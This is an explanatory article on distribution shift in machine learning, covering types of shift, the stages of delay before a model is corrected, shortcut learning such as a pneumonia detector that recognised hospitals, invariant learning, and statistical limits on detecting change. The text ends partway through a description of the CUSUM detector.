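# Distribution shift and the delay in AI responses to rare and novel events

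## What distribution shift is and where the delay arises

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Banks, hospitals, weather services and online shops all use models trained on past cases, and these models tend to become less accurate when new cases stop resembling the old ones. The drop in accuracy may not be visible in the model's output. A lender may discover that its model for predicting defaults has gone wrong only when loans go unpaid, months after borrowers' circumstances changed, and it then needs more time to find the cause and put a better model in place. Researchers therefore study both why models fail under new conditions and how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it.

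### Fitting a model to past cases

Suppose the lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. It collects records of past loans. Each record holds some inputs, written x (income, credit score, size of the loan relative to the house), and a correct answer or label, written y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. The model f is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns x into a predicted probability. Training computes a penalty ℓ for the error on each record and adjusts the numbers to bring down the average penalty over all n records:

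$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The lender cares about the expected penalty on loans it has yet to make, but it cannot compute that, so it minimises the empirical risk in the hope that the expected penalty will be small too. This method is called *empirical risk minimisation*, and *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes it as the dominant approach to building predictive models. It relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that a model that does well on past loans will also do well on future ones.

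The standard form of this assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A distribution, p(x, y), gives how often each combination of inputs x and answer y occurs. If past and future loans are independent random draws from the same distribution, enough past loans reveal that distribution, and the model's error on past loans kept out of training is a fair estimate of its error on future ones. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives two ways this can fail. The draws may depend on one another, as a thousand mortgages in a town with one employer would, and then the measured error may approach the true error slowly or never. Or the new cases may come from a different distribution, and then the measured error is an estimate of the model's error on the old distribution rather than the new one.

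The model itself can cause the second failure. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a hypothetical lender that finds that applicants who wear Oxford shoes tend to repay and those who wear sneakers tend to default, and starts approving loans based on footwear. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, without becoming any more likely to repay.

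The one-urn assumption restates an older problem. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume asked what reasoning leads from the fact that past bread was nourishing to the belief that the next loaf will be. Logic alone does not supply it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Neither does experience, because every argument from experience already assumes "that the future will be conformable to the past", which is the point in question. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. A lender who tests a model on old loans faces the same problem, because the test shows that the model works on loans like those but not whether next year's loans will be like them.

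Machine learning has its own version of the argument, the no-free-lunch theorems, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule gets every morning right in one of them, one morning wrong in three, two mornings wrong in three, and every morning wrong in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule does as well as guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the assumption that they are equally likely, since it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, but they keep a weaker conclusion that no rule that works from data alone succeeds in all circumstances. They also discuss a reply to Hume by the philosopher Elliott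 Sober, who argued that each inference needs some assumption of its own, but that no single assumption has to support them all. On this view, the lender doesn't have to defend the uniformity of nature, only the narrower claim that borrowers with a given record will default next year about as often as last year. That claim also needs support, so the regress continues, but the lender can at least check it, and it can turn out false.

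### Three kinds of shift in one loan model

The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored in two ways. One is p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is the frequency of each kind of applicant and p(y|x) is the chance of default for that kind. The other is p(y) p(x|y), where p(y) is the overall default rate and p(x|y) describes the typical records of defaulters and repayers. Types of shift are usually named according to which factor changes. Suppose the lender fitted its model in good years and then a recession begins.

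In **covariate shift**, the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, more loan applicants may have low incomes and heavy debts, but an applicant with any given record is as likely to default as before. What the model learned is still true, but its average error can rise because more of the applicants are now of a kind it fits badly.

In **label shift**, the frequency of each correct answer changes while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. For example, the default rate might climb from 2% to 6% in a recession while defaulters' records look the same as before. If a certain record is four times as common among defaulters as among repayers, an applicant with that record had default odds of (0.02/0.98) × 4 before the recession, a probability of about 7.5%. The odds are now (0.06/0.94) × 4, a probability of about 20%. The old model's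 probabilities are far too low, but it still ranks applicants correctly, and multiplying all its odds by about 3.1 corrects them.

In **concept drift**, the correct answer for the same input changes. Two applicants with the same income, score and deposit, one from before the recession and one from during it, carry different risks, because the second is more likely to lose a job or see the house become worth less than the loan. Label shift also changes the right probability for a given record, as the arithmetic above shows, but in concept drift the typical defaulter changes too, so no single correction works for every applicant. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. They found that both logistic regression, the traditional method in consumer credit, and machine-learning methods could be very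 inaccurate on loans from later years, and that the failures were not confined to the housing boom. Their explanation is that the relationship between the facts known on the day of the loan and the later events that trigger default changed over time. They also describe an earlier test in which a model fitted to risky loans from 2003 underpredicted defaults on similar loans from 2006 by roughly 40%.

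Other authors call a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift" and a change in p(y|x) "real drift". Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that the types seldom occur alone, and a mixture can be misleading. In *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) compared mortgages bought by the American housing-finance company Fannie Mae in the second quarters of 2006 and 2010. The default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because banks had stopped lending to risky applicants. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, it fell from 6.36% to 2.77%, but the 2006 model predicted only 2.4% when given the records of the 2010 borrowers in that group. Their repayment had improved less than their records had. The gap is modest, and two quarters of data cannot settle its cause, but anyone watching only the default rate would have concluded that the risk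 for borrowers with similar records had fallen, when it had apparently risen.

Some shifts do no damage. The term *harmful shift* is for one that raises a model's error beyond a stated tolerance.

### When people come to want something else

A change in preferences is concept drift. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a reader who follows a stream of property news while looking for a flat. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to her, but articles about holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the writing style, the inputs shift but her interests stay the same. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses, the proportion of relevant articles changes. When she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwelling houses stop being relevant. The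 same articles keep arriving in the same proportions, so inspecting them could not reveal this change.

The cause is a fact about the reader that the model's inputs leave out. Widmer and Kubat (1996) call such facts "hidden contexts" in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. The type of a shift therefore depends partly on what the designers chose to record. If the inputs had included "bought a house last month", the reader's change would have been a covariate shift, and a model with enough earlier buyers in its data could have handled it. Similarly, if a lender adds the unemployment rate to its model's inputs, a rise in unemployment becomes a covariate shift, which the model can handle if the lender's records cover a period of high unemployment.

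### Rare, unprecedented, sudden, gradual

A *rare event* has few examples in the training data, and an *unprecedented event* has none. Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 past loans, ten of which went to people who had recently been unemployed, and a recession then raises that share to one applicant in ten. Training on an average gave those ten loans a thousandth of the total weight. The standard correction for covariate shift, described in *Dive into Deep Learning*, multiplies the weight of each past case by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. Here the ratio is 0.1/0.001, so each of the ten loans gets 100 times its original weight. This gives an estimate, though a shaky one because it rests on ten people. With no such loans on record, the ratio would have a zero denominator and there would be no cases to reweight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026)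 shows that the usual measure of concept drift is also ill-defined where new inputs have no counterpart among the old, because there is no earlier answer to compare with. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction between inputs that concentrate in one part of the range the model already covers ("zoom-in" drift) and inputs from outside that range ("expansionary" drift).

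Whether an event is unprecedented depends on the training data. A recession is unprecedented for a model fitted to five years of growth, even though economists have studied many recessions. A rare event also doesn't require a shift, since a one-in-a-thousand case will occasionally turn up even if the distribution stays the same. Gama and colleagues argue that such an outlier requires no adaptation. But the first case of a lasting change can look identical to a harmless outlier, and only further cases can distinguish them.

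Shifts also differ in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a change as the distance between its start and end points. A sudden change has zero width, as when an engineer replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently or, in an example from *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a pandemic alters what people buy. A gradual change has positive width, and old and new conditions alternate for a while, as when a reader keeps returning to flat listings before giving them up. Change can also happen in many small steps, as when a sensor wears out, or bring back an earlier state, as when a fashion returns. Researchers commonly measure width in number of cases, which hides large differences in calendar time. A card-payment system may process ten thousand cases in a morning, while a small mortgage lender may take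 several years to do so.

### The stages of the delay

Between a change in the world and a working replacement for the model there are seven stages.

| Stage | What sets its length | Where control lies |
|---|---|---|
| The change happens | How fast conditions move | Outside the system |
| Enough cases accumulate | Volume of cases; size of the change | Volume of business, and how efficiently the algorithm uses each case |
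| Correct answers arrive | How long the outcome takes to appear; whether anyone records it | The outcome itself, and the organisation's choice of what to record |
| An alarm sounds | The detection rule and the tolerance for false alarms | The algorithm, at a threshold people choose |
| People find the cause | Staff, records, how mixed the shift is | The organisation |
| Developers change the model | Supply of labelled cases from after the change; computing time | Both |
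| The new version goes into use | Testing, approval, release schedule | The organisation |

The wait for correct answers, or *label delay*, varies widely. Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, in *An overview of concept drift applications*, contrast food sales, where the true figure is available at the next time step, with credit scoring, where the lender typically waits a fixed period such as a year. A spam filter can get an answer on demand by asking the user. In Kiefer and Mayock's mortgage data, a loan counts as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower falls 90 days behind or something worse happens. A default can therefore show up within months, but the full default rate for any month's lending takes two years to establish, and loans often enter the database a month or two late.

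*Detection delay* is the time, or number of observations, between a change and the alarm for it. Its trade-off with false alarms has its own mathematical theory. An alarm that monitors only the inputs doesn't need to wait for labels. It can detect the lender's new mix of applicants but will miss the reader who bought a house, because detecting a changed relation between input and answer typically requires labels.

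Label delay can also slow the response a second time, when developers refit the model. Refitting requires labelled cases from after the change, and if the alarm came early, based on little evidence or on inputs alone, developers may have to wait for more of them. The stages overlap, because labels for early cases arrive while later cases are still accumulating, so the total delay is not the sum of the stages' lengths.

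Some systems update without human involvement. Gama and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model predicts, receives the true answer after some time, and updates itself. A firm can also retrain on a fixed schedule from a moving window of recent data. This removes the alarm and diagnosis steps, leaving only the wait for labels and for the next scheduled retraining. However, a system that updates itself on every run of odd cases will sometimes adapt to noise. Nobody changes a *static model* after its release, so its error lasts as long as the new conditions do.

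How much a better algorithm helps depends on which stage takes longest. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a month and its detector needs 1,000 completed outcomes to raise an alarm. A detector that needs half as many would save about a week of lending, but the outcomes can take up to two years to arrive. For a spam filter that gets prompt user reports, the detector and the release process may account for nearly all of the delay. For each kind of system and change, the evidence has to establish which stage takes longest and whether the available remedies shorten that stage.

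## Why correlations from the past fail under new conditions

A model needs correcting when something that predicted the answer in its training data stops predicting it. Training cannot detect this in advance because it measures errors only on past cases. If a vehicle's colour helps predict the answer in the training data, using it lowers the average error, so the fitted model will use it whether or not it helps elsewhere.

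*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert, so the network can classify most of them correctly by checking for green. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers call a feature like the green background a *shortcut feature*, and its link with the answer a spurious correlation. Cows on beaches are a covariate shift, because the backgrounds have changed but the correct label for a cow has not. A network that had learned the animals' shapes would have recognized the cow on the beach, but both rules fit the training photographs.

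A shortcut sometimes fits past data better than a feature that stays reliable when conditions change. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a shape feature gave the right answer about 85% of the time. When a colour feature agreed with the answer 98% of the time, a model trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data, but only 14% on test data with the colour relation reversed. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. Anyone choosing between the two models by their accuracy on the training data would have picked the one that failed on the test data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a similar test with photographs of trucks and buses. When the researchers strengthened the link between trucks and the colour white from 75% to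 90%, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on a test set without the colour bias fell by 21%.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also lists image textures, uncommon words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data as known shortcuts. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems, and found that those meant to judge text and images together had learned shortcuts that used only the text. A correction raised their average accuracy on six tests outside the training distribution from 68.1% to 78.5%.

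### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

A well-known medical case from 2018 involved networks with about seven million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but it is still useful because the researchers traced the problem in detail. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 1.0% in Indiana and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there was also more likely to count doubtful cases as pneumonia.

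The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. But its AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, so it ranked patients from different hospitals much better than patients from the same hospital.

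The difference in pneumonia rates explains this. In the pooled data, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could learn this ranking because the hospital can be identified from the images. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the hospital without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

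To test whether the hospitals' pneumonia rates were responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
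| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on familiar hospitals, but its score in Indiana did not improve. The shortcut may also have made the network worse at reading X-rays, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the error ranges of its figures overlap. In the main test, the network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than within either of its own hospitals. It had kept its skill at the new site, but it would have been a mistake to expect its combined score of 0.931 on the familiar hospitals to hold elsewhere.

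Training a model for one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were in an inverted colour scheme, which the researchers noticed only when they reviewed the images by hand. If the hospital bought new scanners, such a model's predictions could shift without any change in the patients.

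A later study suggests that average scores can hide failures of this kind. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 new images, models that did better on the old collections also tended to do better on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the old collections tended to do worse. This result calls for some caution because an algorithm had searched for a subset with the lowest possible correlation. However, the researchers used separate models to choose the subset and to test it, and the reversal didn't appear in random subsets or in the most misclassified images. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect,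 such as how many patients a better model would misdiagnose.

### A bound on the error under new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when conditions change. Let h be a model from some class H, such as all linear formulas in a given set of inputs. Write S for the old conditions and T for the new ones. Then

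$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)\;+\;\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)\;+\;\lambda$$

The left side is the model's error rate on new cases, and the first term on the right is its error rate on old ones, which the developers can measure.

The second term is a distance between the old and new inputs. For any two models in the class, the gap is the difference between how often they disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The distance is twice the largest gap over all such pairs. It can be estimated roughly, without labels, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier fails, the distance is probably small. Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds another term to the bound, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled cases grows.

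The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on old cases and error on new cases that any single model in the class can achieve.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h\*. On new cases, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most half the distance. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The bound is therefore the sum of h\*'s error rate on new cases, both models' error rates on old cases, and half the distance.

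The reader who bought a house shows why λ matters. Suppose articles about dwelling houses and holiday homes make up 20% of her news, and the purchase reverses which of them are relevant. The articles haven't changed, so the distance is zero. But any single model must be wrong about each of those articles either before or after the purchase, so λ is at least 20%. A model that was perfect before is now wrong 20% of the time, even though both measurable terms on the right are still zero.

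Calculating λ requires the error of h\* on new cases, which can't be measured without correct answers for those cases. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those answers to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt the old model. In their own experiments, which predicted whether Amazon reviews were favourable, they assumed that λ was negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for a book as for a saucepan. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, but it is a judgement about the subject that the unlabelled data could not confirm. A lender can measure the distance as soon as applications arrive, but can't estimate λ until enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

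The bound is also loose. The estimated distance from reviews of books and DVDs to clothing reviews was large enough by itself to allow an error rate worse than a coin toss. More distant products did lead to higher errors, as the theory predicts. For the X-ray networks, the bound would guarantee almost nothing, because a network could pick out about 96% of Indiana's images and the distance would therefore be close to its maximum. Much of that distance might come from scanners and metal tokens that have no bearing on disease.

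### How little a rare case counts

In the earlier example, ten of a lender's 10,000 past loans went to people who had recently been unemployed, too few to affect an average much. Suppose the lender can choose between two simple models. Model A makes 400 errors on the 9,990 ordinary loans and gets all ten loans to recently unemployed people wrong, for a total of 410. Model B makes 415 errors on the ordinary loans and none on those ten. Training selects A because it makes fewer total errors. If a recession then raises the share of recently unemployed applicants to one in ten, and the error rates within each group stay the same, A will be wrong 13.6% of the time and B 3.7%.

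A large neural network can often avoid this choice by fitting the ordinary loans with a general rule and memorising the exceptions. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that good performance may depend on such memorisation. He counts an example's label as memorised if the model predicts it correctly after training on that example but would probably get it wrong if the example were left out of training. He treats the data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle, and supposes that a network may be unable to label members of a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one of them.

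In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, fitting its one example may reduce future error by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, fitting the example gains almost nothing. A single example doesn't reveal how rare its subpopulation is, so a learner has to memorise the useless examples to benefit from the useful ones. The combined benefit can be large. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first). About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

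Some evidence for this comes from privacy-protecting training methods, which prevent memorisation by limiting the effect of any single example. Feldman cites a comparison in which such a method reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text also support his account, but warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong.

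Feldman's argument doesn't involve a shift, and it assumes that fitting one example helps with similar ones. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gives a reason to doubt how far that help extends. The paper examines networks trained on data with shortcuts, including Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The networks classified the typical pictures by a shared rule and fitted the exceptions one by one. The same disturbance to the input reversed their answers far more often on the exceptions than on the typical pictures. Accuracy was 57.3% on the group of birds they classified least accurately. Giving the detected exceptions more influence raised it to 80.8%, and using the true group labels raised it to 85.8%.

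Such corrections need enough exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the scores used to choose among corrected models considerably overstated their later test performance. With only two examples of a group to check against, a model can get both right by luck. An unprecedented event, such as a storm stronger than any on record, has no examples to memorise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine rare examples they have memorised, which might help if each part of the new event has occurred before.

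### Learning only what stays stable

Shortcuts hold in some conditions and fail in others, so *invariant learning* looks for relations that hold in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the training data into environments, such as different countries or hospitals, instead of pooling it. If cows appear on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass varies, so the learner should drop it and rely on the cow's shape, which predicts "cow" equally well in both countries.

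Whether a correlation holds under new conditions is closely related to causation. "Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example in which a cause X₁ affects an outcome Y, which affects X₂, with random noise at each step. The environments differ in the amount of noise in X₁ and Y. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Ordinary regression on both inputs fits better, but it relies mostly on X₂, the effect. When the noise variance is 10, the weights are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂, and when it is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. If a faulty instrument then gave a reading of a million for X₂, the regression's prediction would be wrong by more than 900,000, while the prediction from X₁ alone would not change.

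To apply this to images, where nobody can list the causes in advance, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation*:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here Φ turns the raw input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Rᵉ is the average error in training environment e. The constraint requires the same w to minimize the error in every environment. A Φ that includes the green background violates this constraint because the best weight for green is different in each country. The exact problem is very hard to solve, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty.

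Two theoretical papers soon showed that invariant risk minimization can easily fail. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data with some stable features and dₑ features that vary by environment. In the linear case, the method finds the right predictor if there are more than dₑ training environments, and otherwise relies on unstable features. An image may have thousands of unstable features, while a typical dataset has a handful of environments. In the non-linear case, a predictor can look almost perfect on the training environments but be nearly always wrong where the unstable correlations reverse. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that the practical version of the method can miss obvious invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

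Tests on real data were also discouraging. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, found that no method for generalising to new domains consistently beat ordinary training on image data. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), examined 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about health, work, education and politics. For each task they used existing research to identify the features that cause the outcome. To predict diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models limited to causes, in both the old domain and the new one. The causal models had much less information (5 of 7,491 features for deaths in hospital), which helps to explain their lower accuracy, but their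 accuracy also fell at least as much as that of the models using every feature when they moved to the new domain.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the chosen causes were unstable. In the income task, the relation between income and supposed causes such as place of birth and race changed greatly between domains, while many non-causal features barely changed. In their simulation, the model with all features outperformed the causal model until the non-causal relations reversed, and then the causal model did better. Both sides therefore accept the theory but disagree about how often its conditions occur. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading benchmarks and concluded that most contain no shift that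 would make shortcuts harmful, so ordinary training was bound to look good on them. They recommend using data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

Other recent work favours using more information than causes alone. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) tested models of intensive-care patients on new data, including later admissions. A model limited to direct causes remained accurate, but it was more accurate when it could use all the variables. Improvements on image benchmarks may also have little to do with invariance. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that recent methods start from networks already trained on web-scale data, and ask whether that explains the gains.

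*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that some older methods did worse than ordinary training on three benchmarks designed so that shortcuts fail. A new method that prepares for a range of plausible new conditions improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on celebrity faces and 6.6% on coloured digits. It uses a small number of unlabelled cases from the new conditions, so it cannot begin until the change has started.

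### Stability is also a guess from past cases

Invariant learning does not solve Hume's problem of induction. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past, and their method bases that expectation on the training environments. A relation that held in all of them may still fail in a new one. Nastl and Hardt similarly describe the invariance that each method assumes as untestable. Rosenfeld and colleagues show mathematically that, in the non-linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues' method is reliable only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones.

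Defenders of invariant learning can reply that some evidence of stability is much better than none. Ordinary training relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past as a whole. Invariant learning relies only on the weaker assumption that the future will differ from the past in the same ways that past environments differed from one another. People can also use knowledge from outside the data. Someone who knows why technicians place a metal token on an X-ray knows that it gives no information about the lungs, and can remove it without waiting for a model to fail at another hospital. That knowledge also comes from past experience, but from a much wider range of it than one set of images.

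How much it helps to compare past environments depends on how they differed. Suppose a lender treats each American state as an environment and finds that borrowers with a given credit score have the same risk of default in all fifty. If house prices were rising in every state when the lender collected the data, the comparison cannot show what happens to that risk when prices fall nationwide.

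## Mathematical limits on noticing and following a change

When house prices start to fall, loans made under the new conditions begin to enter the lender's records. How soon these loans correct the lender's estimates depends on how fast they arrive and how much weight the estimates still give to old loans.

### Averages and windows

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to average over all past cases. Suppose a system has handled 10,000 cases at a failure rate of 1%, with about 100 failures, and the true rate then jumps to 5%. After m new cases, the average is (100 + 0.05m)/(10,000 + m). The average takes 10,000 new cases to reach 3%, halfway to the new rate, 30,000 to reach 4%, and 390,000 to reach 4.9%. A longer record slows the average further. After 100,000 cases at 1%, reaching 3% takes another 100,000 cases.

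An average over the last 1,000 cases reaches 3% after 500 new ones, and after 1,000 it contains no old cases. But a shorter window is noisier, so its average moves more even when the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate stays at 1%, an average of 1,000 cases is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for an average of 10,000.

The best length depends on how fast the true value moves. Suppose it rises by d at each step, and each observation adds independent noise with variance s². Averaging the last w observations cuts the noise variance to s²/w. But those observations are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags the truth by about dw/2. The expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance and the squared lag:

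$$\frac{s^2}{w}+\frac{d^2w^2}{4}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −s²/w² + d²w/2 = 0, so the best window is

$$w=\left(\frac{2s^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If the failure rate climbs steadily from 1% to 5% over 10,000 cases, d is 0.000004 and s² is about 0.029 near the middle of the climb. The best window is then about 1,540 cases, and the estimate is typically off by half a percentage point. If the rate climbed eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and the typical error would double. Doubling the best window length raises the typical error by 29% and halving it raises the error by 19%, so a window that is too short is safer than one that is too long by the same factor.

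A similar trade-off applies to whole models. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) considers a distribution that changes by at most Δ per step and a class of models with VC dimension ν, a measure of how many different rules the class can express. The best window is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and leaves an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). Earlier researchers had proved that no method can improve on that order of error. More flexible models need longer windows, and in this worst-case analysis they follow a change less closely.

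These formulas require the speed of the drift, which designers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm works without estimating it. The algorithm starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window while the last r cases and the last 2r cases give similar results, allowing for noise. When the two differ by more than that, it stops and uses the last r. Its error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, and it loses almost no accuracy when there is no drift. The constant may be large, since the proof multiplies the noise term by 21, so the theorem is a better guide to how the error grows than to its size. The algorithm also needs correct answers for the recent cases, so label delay limits it as it does any other method.

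### The total cost of following a moving target

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, calculated what a changing environment costs over a long run of T decisions. Their measure is *regret*, the total extra cost compared with someone who knew the best decision at every step. They limit the amount of change by a budget V, which adds up the largest change in the cost of any decision from each step to the next. For convex costs (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum) and noisy information about their slope, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

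$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

Restarting an ordinary learning algorithm every (T/V)^(2/3) steps is a simple way to achieve this. As the average change per step, V/T, grows, this interval shrinks at the same rate as the best window. A firm that retrains on a fixed schedule is in effect choosing a restart interval.

Without any change, regret in this setting is of order √T. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 over a million decisions, compared with 10,000 for a fixed budget of change. In both cases the average regret per decision shrinks as the run gets longer. If conditions keep changing at a steady pace, the budget grows in proportion to T, and so does regret. No method can then bring the average regret down to zero, however long it runs.

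Designers must also guess the budget V, and guessing too low weakens the guarantee. Besbes and colleagues calculate that if the restart interval suits a fixed budget but the real budget grows as T^(1/4), the guaranteed limit on regret rises from order T^(3/4) to order T^(11/12), a tenfold difference at a million decisions.

The proof that no method can do better relies on changes too small to detect in time. At the start of each batch of steps, the environment picks one of two nearly identical cost functions at random. The batches are too short for any method to reliably tell which one is in use, yet the small losses from guessing wrong add up. The loss from following a change therefore depends partly on how quickly a method can detect it.

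### The CUSUM detector

A window follows a change without ever announcing it. A detector raises an alarm, which lets people look for the cause. The standard example is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It requires two distributions, f₀ for normal conditions and f₁ for the change that the designer wants to catch, and works as follows:

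1. Start a score S at zero.
2. For each new case x, compute ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). This number is positive if the case is more likely under the new conditions and negative if it is more likely under the old ones.
3. Add it to the score. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b.

In symbols, the score after case t is

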